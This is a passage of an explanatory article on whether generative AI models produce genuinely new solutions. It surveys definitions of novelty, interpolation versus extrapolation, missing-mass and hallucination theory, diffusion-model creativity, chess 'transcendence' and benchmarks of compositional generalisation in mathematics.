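# Do generative models produce genuinely new solutions, and how is novelty measured?

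## What would count as a new solution?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, code, molecular structures or other artefacts after training on a large collection of existing examples. The best-known kind is the large language model, which generates text. Engineers first train it to imitate human writing by adjusting it until it predicts that writing well. Yet companies and researchers now present some of its outputs as new proofs, programs and scientific ideas. People disagree about whether these outputs are new, partly over facts but in good part over what "new" means, because an output can be new in one common sense and old in another.

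### How a model produces an output

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens, it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. In pretraining, the first stage, engineers run the model over a huge corpus of text and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, so that it gives as much probability as possible to the token that actually follows. In the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), they maximise

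$$\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which adds up, over the positions t in the text, the log-probability of the true next token given all the tokens before it. Researchers call the outcome of this stage the base model.

After a user supplies a prompt, the computer draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) states. This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, that exact answer turns up about once in 38,000 tries.

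Users can also set a number called the temperature. The software divides the model's raw scores by this number before turning them into probabilities, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 2. Raising the temperature makes rare tokens more likely, whether or not they are good.

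A language model's function for turning scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero, so in principle the model could produce any text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. Its support in the mathematical sense, meaning all outputs with non-zero probability, therefore includes every text. Judging what a model can do requires a stricter definition that counts only outputs with a high enough probability to matter in practice. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this measurable by testing which verified solutions a model reaches within a stated number of samples. The result depends on that number, so a solution with a probability of one in a billion is out of reach with a thousand samples but within reach with ten billion.

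After pretraining, developers usually train the model further with rewards. In one common method, the model answers a question, a verifier checks the answer, and training raises the probability of answers that pass. A verifier is anything that decides whether a proposed solution is correct, such as a program, a proof checker or a laboratory experiment. The basic objective is the average reward, with no term for resemblance to anything a person wrote. So the finished model, unlike the base model, is only partly trained to imitate.

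### New to what?

At least three meanings of "new" are in circulation.

- New to the training data: neither the output nor anything close to it occurs in the data on which engineers trained the model.
- New to the base model: before further training, the model would practically never have produced the output, however often anyone sampled it.
- New to people: no person had found or published the result before.

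In an invented example, a furniture maker wants to cut nineteen identical shelves from one sheet of plywood, but the best layout in the handbooks yields eighteen. A model trained with rewards on cutting problems produces a layout for nineteen, and a small program confirms that the pieces fit. The engineers search the training data and find nothing like it, so the layout is new relative to that data. They then sample ten thousand layouts from the base model and find this one thirty times, so reward training made the layout common, but it is not new relative to the base model. Later, a reader sends in the same layout from a 1962 trade magazine that nobody had digitised, which shows that it is not new to people either.

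Suppose a scan of that magazine page did appear once among the billions of training pages but left no usable trace in the base model. The layout would not be new to the training data, but it could still be new to the base model. A solution that is new to people is nearly always new to the training data too, because people wrote most of that data (machine-written text is the exception). But a solution that is new to the training data may already be known to people, as with a layout printed in a magazine that the data doesn't include.

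Outsiders can seldom check any of this for a commercial model. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, notes that much of the training data is private, that the public has no tools for searching it, and that a result may appear there in another language or formulation, where even a good search would miss it. The usual form of this problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, which means a high score may reflect recall. Mossel wants anyone who credits a discovery to an AI system to publish the data in searchable form, along with the training code, the model and the full record of prompts and replies. He names IBM's Granite models as a rare case where the developer has released the data, training procedure and model.

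Mossel also proposes that a lemma is evidence of plagiarism if someone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data, and evidence of reasoning if nobody can. The test for plagiarism is reasonable, but the test for reasoning is too generous, because a page of random letters would also pass it.

### New and also good

Random text is new in nearly every sense but worthless, so any sensible account of novelty must also require quality. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of creativity tests for language models, scores quality separately because strings of random words would otherwise be rated highly creative.

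In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine originality and quality into a single score. Originality is the share of an output's short word sequences that never occur in the training data, and quality is rated from 0 to 1. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either part is low. An output with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 gets 0.18, where an ordinary average would give it 0.5. When they raised the sampling temperature of OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, in steps from 0.5 to 2, originality kept rising, but the combined score rose at first and then fell as the text degenerated.

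For poems and stories, the quality score has to come from a judge, and judges disagree. Padmakumar and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and its scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.53 and 0.62. A verifier can often check a proof or a program, which is one reason why arguments about machine discovery rely so heavily on mathematics and code. But correctness is also a weak requirement. If a model adds two forty-digit numbers that nobody has ever added, the sum may be right, absent from the training data and new to people, but no one would call it a discovery.

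The best-known account of what is missing comes from the philosopher Margaret Boden, who says in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that a creative idea is new, surprising and valuable. She calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but the girl's remark is still imaginative, unless an adult had been giving her the parts of it. Historical creativity corresponds to "new to people". Psychological creativity has no single counterpart in a language model, because it is unclear whether the training text or what the base model could already produce should stand in for the girl's past. An idea can be new relative to one but not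 the other, as the plywood case showed.

Boden also distinguishes three ways in which new ideas arise:

- Combining: someone puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a physicist does who compares an atom to the solar system.
- Exploring: someone finds a possibility inside an established style of thought, such as an unplayed line in chess or an unmade molecule of a known type.
- Transforming: someone changes the rules of the style, so that ideas which were impossible before become possible.

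Computers can easily produce candidates by combining ideas or changing rules, and most of the difficulty lies in judging them. A program can pair ideas endlessly, but Boden argues that creative combination differs from shaking marbles in a bag, because people keep a combination only if they find an intelligible link between its parts. She considers transformation alone no more impressive. When she wrote, programs that rewrote their own rules at random were already producing startling images, but people picked the best ones in each generation. The hard part was stating the standard of selection clearly enough for a program to apply it. Where people could state it, as in an early system for locating leaks in oil pipelines, the program did its own selecting.

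Critics of current systems often draw the line close to where Boden does. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026) says AI models are very good at searching and recombining existing ideas but weak at building substantial new theory. This is a fair description of the results available that summer, but it is hard to use as a test because the verdict depends on how one defines the conceptual space beforehand. When a tool from number theory solves a geometry problem, a geometer may feel that the rules of the subject have changed, while a number theorist may see a familiar tool in an unfamiliar place.

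### Why "outside the training distribution" needs care

One could try to avoid these judgement calls with geometry. Suppose a data set records the height and weight of a thousand people. Each person is a point on a sheet of paper, and a rubber band stretched around all the points encloses their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the usual definition, in which a new point inside the hull is interpolation and one outside it is extrapolation. This would give a test for novelty if "merely recombining the data" meant interpolation and "going beyond the data" meant extrapolation.

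This test does not work because, in high dimensions, nearly every new point falls outside the hull. A point lies outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of its measurements is larger than the same sum for every training point. Few new points have such a sum when there are two measurements, but with a thousand there are so many possible sums that almost every new point has one. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is larger than $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if N is smaller. As a rough guide, that threshold is about 11 trillion points at 100 dimensions. At 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit, the threshold has 116 digits.

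Balestriero and colleagues found that the number of training points needed for new points to fall inside their hull grows exponentially, even when artificial data lie along a single winding curve. The growth depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. This answers the objection that real images fill only a thin, curved part of the space of possible pixels. The team also tested ResNet18, an image-recognition network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. With ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90 to 95% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images across three standard collections. With thirty numbers, the shares were 14%, 0% and 1%. Image networks still do well on test images outside the hull, so hull membership is a poor guide to how well a model handles new cases.

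In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer into the few dimensions along which it really varies and got the opposite result, with most test points inside the hull. He still concluded that hull membership was not the relevant criterion. *Over-parameterization* (2022) adds that test images lie outside the hull to a significant but limited extent, which a yes-or-no definition doesn't capture.

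Whether a model interpolates or extrapolates has no bearing on whether a proof it produces is new. Extrapolation is not enough to show creativity, because labelling one more photograph of a cat is also extrapolation in the space of pixels. The claim that models "only interpolate" is therefore false in that space, though it may be true in some compressed inner space.

A case is out of distribution if it comes from a different source, or a different mix of cases, than the training data. This has little to do with whether the case lies outside the hull, though people often confuse the two. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes in an appendix that in high dimensions, handling new cases requires extrapolation even if they come from exactly the same distribution as the old ones. Whether a case is out of distribution also depends on how the training data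 is described. If a model has trained on sums of numbers with up to five digits, a sum of eight-digit numbers is out of distribution when the data is described as "sums of numbers with up to five digits", but in distribution when it is described as "sums in decimal notation". With a corpus as broad as the public web, someone can nearly always find a description that puts a given problem in distribution.

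### The dispute as it stands

As late as June 2025, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) expressed doubt that an AI would produce an incontrovertible example of a good new idea any time soon. That doubt no longer holds, because models have since settled well-known open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean had confirmed the proof. People still disagree about what kind of novelty is involved.

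One view is that models only recombine what people gave them, so the real invention lies in the sources. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) presents a strong version of this view, arguing that a language model could plausibly prove theorems from established premises but has no mechanism for the leap to new premises.

The other side holds that all new ideas, whether from people or machines, are combinations of older ones. On this view, discovery means finding the rare combination that passes a good test.

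The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both can accept that variation without selection yields nothing. Whether a solution counts as new then depends largely on who supplies the selection. According to The Decoder, Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and critic of the industry's direction, wants a system that handles variation, evaluation and retention by itself over long periods. A model falls short of that standard if people supply its problem, verifier and stopping rule, even when it proves something nobody had proved before.

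## How can a model trained to imitate its data produce something outside it?

Selection only helps if some of the attempts are both new and good, and the pretraining objective doesn't reward either. A model that perfectly optimized that objective on a finite data set would copy the data. Theorists have offered several explanations for why real models do something else, based on the statistics of rare events, the design of image networks, and the effects of averaging over many people. These explanations concern different systems and different kinds of novelty.

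### Leaving room for what the data missed

If a botanist records 1,000 plants at random in a forest, and 60 of them belong to species she recorded only once, the chance that the next plant belongs to a species she hasn't recorded is about 6%. If she removed one record at random and treated it as the next plant, there would be a 60 in 1,000 chance that its species appeared nowhere else in her notes. The 6% figure is called a Good-Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It estimates the missing mass, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines as the probability that a new example does not occur in the training sample.

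In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used this idea to explain why language models make things up. They considered facts that no rule determines, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. If half the lunch reports in a training set occur only once, then about half of any new batch of reports will be missing from that set. A model that predicts text well has to match this proportion, so about half the lunch reports it generates will also be missing from the training set. Nearly all of these will be false, because the training data provide no way to distinguish unseen true reports from plausible false ones, which vastly outnumber them.

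The formal result requires the model to be calibrated, which means that the probabilities it gives to statements match, on average, how often those statements occur in real text. For a training set of n documents, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\ge\; \hat m - c - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\hat m$ is the share of monofacts (facts that occur exactly once in the training data), c is the calibration error, F is the number of true facts of the kind in question, and H is the number of possible false ones. With a million documents the last term is 0.007, and for lunches F/H is tiny, so a well-calibrated model makes false statements at a rate close to $\hat m$.

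The bound rests on strict assumptions: the model writes without a prompt, each training document holds at most one such fact and contains no errors, and every unseen statement is, on average, equally likely to be true. The bound also leaves out much of what models write. It does not make errors inevitable in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in the titles of published articles, which usually occur more than once in the training data. Nor does it have to hold for finished chatbots, because further training can reduce false statements while making calibration worse. Kalai and Vempala point to GPT-4, whose calibration worsened after reinforcement learning.

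Taken literally, these assumptions also rule out discovery. If almost all unseen statements are false and each is equally likely to be true, a model can find a true one only by luck. *Innovation* (2026) restates a weaker version, which lets a statement's chance of being true differ from the average by a limited factor, but when the average is close to zero, that chance is still low.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, changed the assumption for some unseen statements. Scientific knowledge makes some unseen statements far more plausible than others. If a sodium compound exists, for instance, a chemist will think the corresponding potassium compound is fairly likely to exist too. The researchers call the set of these more plausible statements the frontier, and assume that each has a probability between α and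 β of being true, given the training data. The old assumption still holds for all other unseen statements.

A trade-off follows directly. When a model produces frontier statements, the expected ratio of discoveries to false statements satisfies

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{false frontier statements}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

If frontier statements have a 5 to 20% chance of being true, the ratio of true to false ones is between 0.05/0.95 and 0.2/0.8, so each discovery comes with 4 to 19 false statements from the frontier. If half of the model's unseen statements fall outside the frontier, where almost nothing is true, each discovery comes with 9 to 39 false statements in total.

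This is little more than the arithmetic of odds, but it holds for any learning method and shows where improvement has to come from. A model can concentrate on its best guesses and move towards β, or someone can check the output, which changes how much time the false statements waste. Nineteen failed proofs use some computing time if a proof checker rejects them automatically, while nineteen failed syntheses may take a laboratory months.

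Uzunoglu and colleagues also bounded how often a model makes discoveries at all. Leaving out small terms that depend on sample size, the expected share of discoveries in its output lies between

$$\alpha\,(1-\rho)\,(\hat m - c) \quad\text{and}\quad \beta\,(\hat m + c),$$

where ρ is the fraction of unseen output that falls outside the frontier. Take a well-calibrated model with 30% monofacts in its training data, half of its unseen output off the frontier, and the same 5 to 20% odds. Between 0.75 and 6% of its output should then be discoveries. The more one-off facts in the data, the higher both limits. If the calibration error is as large as the monofact rate, the lower limit drops to zero. The proof also needs a technical condition, that the groups of statements over which one averages to measure calibration never mix frontier statements with ones the model has seen.

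The weak point is the frontier. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume that the data single out some unseen statements as plausible and that the model assigns them probability, but they do not explain how a network does this, which is most of what we would want to know. They also concede that α and β are hard to estimate, so the bounds are more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

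### Testing the prediction on materials and DNA

To test that direction, they fine-tuned two models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, the model receives a list of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal structure that doesn't identify the atoms. It must then give the exact formula. Training examples came from the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database. Test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version, after both models' knowledge cutoffs.

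In this study, a monofact is a combination of elements that occurs exactly once in the training set. The team built training sets of equal size in which monofacts made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. Each model trained first on 10,000 examples with only the answers, then on 4,000 with reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had been given the correct answers.

Discoveries rose with the monofact rate. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of test materials for which at least one of sixteen sampled answers was right went from 21.3% with no monofacts to 22.5% when half the examples were monofacts and 27.8% when all of them were. More reasoning at test time raised this share, which still increased with the monofact rate. When the team trained on the second-stage data for three or five epochs instead of one, calibration error grew with the monofact rate and discoveries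 no longer increased with it, as the theory predicts.

The genomics task showed the same pattern. The model received a 200-base DNA sequence and the desired change in its regulatory activity in three human cell lines, and had to identify the single edit that produced that change. A sequence counted as a monofact if no other training example shared more than 150 bases with it. The team held out test examples at random because the whole data set came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

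Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether one-off examples increase discoveries simply by making the training set more varied. They kept the number of examples at 10,000 and the number of element combinations at 5,000 while raising the monofact rate from 0 to 40%, and discoveries still increased. This rules out the number of combinations as the cause, but the design also changes how evenly the examples are spread across combinations. At 0%, every combination has two examples, while at 40%, 4,000 combinations have one each and the remaining 1,000 have six each.

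The appendix includes a result that fits the theory less well. Under the theory, more monofacts should lead a model to produce more unseen statements, some true and more of them false. On held-out materials from the same 2024 database, discoveries and false answers did rise together. On the 2025 materials, however, 98 to 99% of the output was unseen at every monofact rate, so there was almost no room for an increase. The gain came from a higher proportion of correct answers, which should be roughly fixed by the domain under the theory. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the change in the data, since their theorem applies to the distribution that produced the training set, and the later materials have a very different mix of elements. That is reasonable, but it means the headline result supports the practical advice about rare examples more than it supports the explanation. The experiment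 also counted element combinations in a small fine-tuning set, while the theory is based on counts of statements in all the training data.

Exact recovery of a held-out answer is a strict test in one way, because a different formula that met all the requirements would count as a failure. It is lenient in other ways. The prompt names the elements, so the model only has to find their proportions, and the structure description comes from the target material itself, so nobody searching for an unknown material would have it. Without that description, success at the highest monofact rate fell from 27.8% to 20.6%, although the gain from monofacts stayed about the same, at 6.7 points. Every target was also already in a database. The test therefore shows that the model can give correct answers it very probably never saw, but not that it can find a material nobody has recorded or choose a question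 worth asking.

### Image models that fail to copy

We can specify exactly what an image generator would do if it imitated its training data perfectly. To train a diffusion model, engineers add noise to each picture in steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to remove it. To generate a picture, the computer starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. At each step, the network provides a direction for changing the pixels, derived from a quantity called the score.

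Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the ideal score for a finite set of training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1-a}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i(x)\,\bigl(\sqrt{a}\,x_i - x\bigr).$$

Here x is the current noisy image, and a is a number that falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise. $W_i(x)$ is the probability that x was made by adding noise to training image i. Each training image pulls x toward itself, and the pull is stronger when this probability is higher. Moving closer to an image raises its probability, so a single image soon dominates and the process ends in an exact copy of it. A perfectly trained diffusion model would therefore only reproduce its training images, and any originality in real models must come from falling short of their training objective.

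Kamb and Ganguli attribute this shortfall to two built-in limits of convolutional networks, a common design for images. One is locality, which means the network decides how to change a pixel by looking only at a small window around it. The other is translation symmetry, which means it applies the same rule everywhere and so cannot tell where in the picture a window lies. The best score under these limits also has a formula, so Kamb and Ganguli could generate pictures from it without training a network.

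With translation symmetry but no locality, the formula produces only shifted copies of training images. With locality but no symmetry, each region of the picture comes to match the same region of some training image, and distant regions may match different images. With both constraints, any region can match a patch from anywhere in any training image. Each pixel in the finished picture equals the centre pixel of the training patch that best matches the area around that pixel, so the picture is a mosaic in which neighbouring pieces fit together.

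Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect model could produce only those two images, but a model that sees only a three-by-three window around each pixel can produce any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. An image with a black left half and a white right half qualifies, because a pixel at the border between the halves still matches six of the nine pixels in its window. A lone white pixel on black doesn't qualify, because the other eight pixels in its window are black. The number of permitted patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

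The theory also predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures using r², the share of variation in one set of pixel values that the other accounts for. The median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96 across two network designs and four standard collections of small images (digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces). On faces, one of the designs better matched the version of the formula without translation symmetry, probably because eyes and mouths are in nearly the same place in every photograph. The formula also reproduced a familiar flaw of networks trained on clothes, which sometimes drew trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the formula's window is under about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture forms without information about how many legs there already are.

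The agreement is impressive, but it depends on the size of the window at each stage, which Kamb and Ganguli measured from the networks themselves and put into the formula. The theory also covers only networks built purely from convolutions. Many current image generators add attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. On an attention-based network trained on small photographs of objects, the median agreement fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 of the formula for perfect copying. The network often seemed to form a coherent object from the predicted mosaic, which the theory can't explain. The patch theory therefore has little direct bearing on the language models behind the recent proofs, which are built around attention.

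Lukoianov and colleagues later disputed this account of where the locality comes from and traced it to the data, according to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026). The best linear noise remover, which depends only on how pixel values vary together in the training set, already relies on nearby pixels for natural images and on distant ones for aligned faces, just as trained networks do. When the researchers changed those statistics with edits too small to see, a network relied on different pixels.

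Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, think neither data statistics nor window size is enough to explain how models produce new images. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The variant with the usual three pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network, produced fairly realistic new faces. With four pooling layers, the network mostly copied training images, and with two it produced badly distorted faces. Data statistics alone can't explain these differences, because every variant had the same training data. Window size alone can't either, because reducing the number of channels made the faces blurry without changing the window. Levine and Weiss conclude that new and realistic pictures appear only when a network's built-in biases suit the kind of image it has to generate.

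*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) starts from a finding that seems to conflict with this. Separately trained image models often turn the same noise into nearly the same picture, even when their designs differ or they trained on non-overlapping parts of a collection. Both findings can probably hold because engineers have settled on designs that suit photographs, whereas Levine and Weiss deliberately moved away from those designs and used very little data. Niedoba and colleagues also improved the predictions by replacing sharp-edged patches with soft ones, in which a pixel's influence can fade gradually. This suggests that the mosaic of square patches is a good approximation of what real networks do, though not an exact description.

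### Outplaying the people in the data

A new output is not necessarily better than the examples a model learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained only to imitate people can outperform all of them. They trained language models with 50 million parameters on written records of chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The training data included moves and results, but not the rules, the board or any measure of how good a move was.

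The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500 when the temperature was 0.001, a setting at which a model almost always picks its most probable continuation. At temperature 1, where they imitate their data faithfully, they lost their advantage over those players.

Suppose that in some position, every player in the data finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly also finds the right move 40% of the time. At a very low temperature, though, it always plays the most likely move, which is the right one. This works like a majority vote, because the players choose the right move more often than any single blunder.

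Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that perfectly imitates a group of experts must sample at a lower temperature to outperform the best of them. Without this step, the model reproduces the average of the experts' distributions, so its expected score is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best one. Lowering the temperature lets the model outperform the best expert exactly when its most probable answer scores higher than that expert does. The proof assumes that all experts face the same situations and contribute equally, that data are unlimited, and that test situations resemble those in training.

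The method therefore fails if the experts make the same mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data were too uniform, and in common positions those players' moves did vary less than the weaker players' moves. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature helped mostly in a few positions. It raised the model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, presumably those where a weak player might blunder. The model was still more likely to lose than to win against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish that Zhang and colleagues tested. They say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

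In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this idea by training models on text by simulated experts about a made-up world, which let them control what each expert knew. Even when each of 100 experts had only a fifth of the facts right, their errors cancelled out and the model answered over 80% of questions correctly.

A model can also do well when the experts share misconceptions, if people write more about what they know. A lawyer comments on law more often than a cryptographer does, so the lawyer's answers are more common in the training text on law. With enough such specialists, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even though each expert knew only 1 or 10% of the facts.

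The hardest case was a question no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who designed a bridge and another where that designer was born, but neither could give the birthplace of the bridge's designer. Abreu and colleagues found that a model with one billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the model wrote down the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly, because at least one expert knew each step. Their framework does not cover what they call skill discovery.

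### Which kind of new?

In the missing-mass account, a discovery is a true statement that happens to be absent from the training sample. A statement counts as true if it has some chance of occurring in the source of the documents, so a discovery is new to the training data, but people may well know it already. Applying the theory to results that are new to people requires assuming that unknown truths lie on the frontier in the same way as known truths that are absent from the sample.

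The patch theory also explains how a model can produce whole pictures that are not in its training data, even though their pieces are. Such pictures are nearly always new to people too, but only in the weak sense that the sum of two random forty-digit numbers is new. This process is what Boden calls combination, but without any judgement of which combinations are worth keeping.

Averaging over experts explains better performance without any new moves, because the model prefers moves that weak players already made often. Joining facts from different experts may produce an answer that no person had worked out, so it comes closest of these accounts to explaining a result that is new to people. None of them explains how a result could be new to the base model. They all describe what imitation alone can produce, so their outputs are the baseline for judging any later training.

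## How well do models do on tasks built to differ from their training data?

Researchers have to measure how far a task can differ from a particular model's training data before the model fails, because theories of imitation don't predict this. Measuring it requires knowing what the model was trained on, which is rarely possible with a commercial model. Some researchers therefore train a model on part of a small artificial world and test it on the rest. The results are clear, but the models may be too simple to matter. Others test the models people care about on invented tasks that are unlikely to resemble anything in existing training data, though they are less certain how new the tasks were to those models.

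### Training on part of a small world

The experimenter picks some basic elements and some rules for changing them, trains a model on certain combinations, and holds back the rest. The experimenter then tests the model by changing one thing at a time: new elements, new combinations of known rules, longer problems, or a different format. If the score drops when only the length has changed, the added length caused the drop.

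Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used strings of letters and two operations, a shift and a rotation. The shift replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The rotation moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem consists of a string and two operations to apply in order, and the model must write the intermediate string before the answer. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought.

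Models solved every problem whose pair of operations had occurred in training. When they were trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, they solved 0.01% of the problems. One model, trained only on a shift followed by a rotation, was asked to shift HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC as the first step, but then rotated instead of shifting again and answered HFCU instead of HUSP.

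Zhao and colleagues trained models on a shift followed by a rotation, then tested them with the order reversed. The models got 100% of the final answers right but none of the intermediate steps. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model could apply them in the trained order and still be right. When the team added a third operation for which order matters, accuracy on reversed pairs was zero.

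Models were just as inflexible about length. After training on four-letter strings, they solved no problems with two, three, five or six letters, and often added or dropped letters to reach four.

Zhao and colleagues also report 0% on operations that never occurred in training, but we can learn little from this. The problems they print contain only letters and labels, so a person who had never seen the rotation label in use couldn't know what it meant either. The failure on new pairs of familiar operations does need explaining.

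They support their interpretation with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where B is the largest possible error on one problem, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no cases in common. The theorem puts a ceiling on error and doesn't predict that error will rise. If the test consists entirely of a pair that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the ceiling is at least 2B, which is twice the largest error possible. The bound then allows anything from a perfect score to complete failure, so the argument depends on the experiments.

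In a widely discussed blog post, *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objected that experiments on a model with about 600,000 parameters are weak evidence about models many thousands of times larger. He also argued that applying two operations in sequence is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and abandoning bad ones. He added that the paper did not compare the model with people, who also do badly outside their own field.

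Zhao and colleagues largely addressed the point about model size in their revised paper. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which then solved 8.5% and 0.01% of problems with new pairs, respectively. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, neither model could solve any one-step problems, which are ordinarily easier, so both had evidently learned a template.

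But this fine-tuning used about three million examples of a single type of puzzle, so the result shows how such narrow training affects a large model. It doesn't show how well the model could have done on the same puzzle if someone had explained the rules to it. Ordinary pretraining contains many combinations of operations, while these models saw at most a handful of pairs, and little in their training pushed them to treat the labels as separate instructions.

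Models quickly learned to handle the unseen pair when about 0.015% of the data in a second round of training came from it. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases. It could equally mean that the models already had the parts and needed very little evidence that those parts could be combined in a new way.

### Harder, combined and unfamiliar problems in mathematics

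In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to mathematics, using 40 problem generators calibrated to a difficult American school competition. They distinguished exploratory, compositional and transformative generalisation, drawing on Boden's account of creativity. For each type, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by rewarding correct answers on 1,000 problems, then tested it on problems of a different kind.

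Exploratory problems need the same method as the training problems but take more steps. For example, a model might have to count the paths from the bottom left to the top right of a grid, moving only right or up, with some cells blocked. It can write 1 in the starting cell, then fill each other open cell with the sum of the numbers to its left and below it. In a three-by-three grid with the centre blocked, this gives 2 paths. A ten-by-ten grid needs the same rule but has a hundred cells.

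Training helped, but unevenly. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained difficulty and by 53 on harder puzzles. On geometry problems, it rose by 31 points at the trained difficulty and by 8 on harder problems. On greatest common divisor problems, accuracy at the fifth level of difficulty stayed at 3% after training on the first four levels.

Compositional problems combine two skills that the model practised separately. One training task was to find the highest common factor of two whole numbers, such as 21,385 and 2,961 (it is 329). Another was to find the real roots of a polynomial, the values at which it equals zero. The test then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

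$$x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 = (x^2+1)(x^3-1), \qquad x^4 - 3x^2 - 4 = (x^2+1)(x^2-4).$$

The answer is x² + 1. Using the two skills one after the other doesn't work, because x² + 1 has no real roots. A model that listed the real roots of each polynomial would get 1 for one polynomial and ±2 for the other, and would wrongly conclude that they had nothing in common.

Reward training produced no improvement on this combination and only small gains on most others, although the best two settings improved by 7.5 and 15 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model learned skills it couldn't combine. That is probably right for some pairs, but the model hadn't mastered every skill individually. Its accuracy on one pattern-matching task rose only from 6 to 22%, so it would usually fail a combined problem that required that skill, even if it combined the skills perfectly.

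Transformative problems look like the training problems, but the method that worked on those becomes unworkable. A training problem might ask how many five-letter words one can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a student can solve by going through the cases. The test problem asks how many words of length n one can make from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. With n = 10, there are 63 ways to divide the ten places among the letters, and each needs its own calculation. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 59,046 for n = 10.

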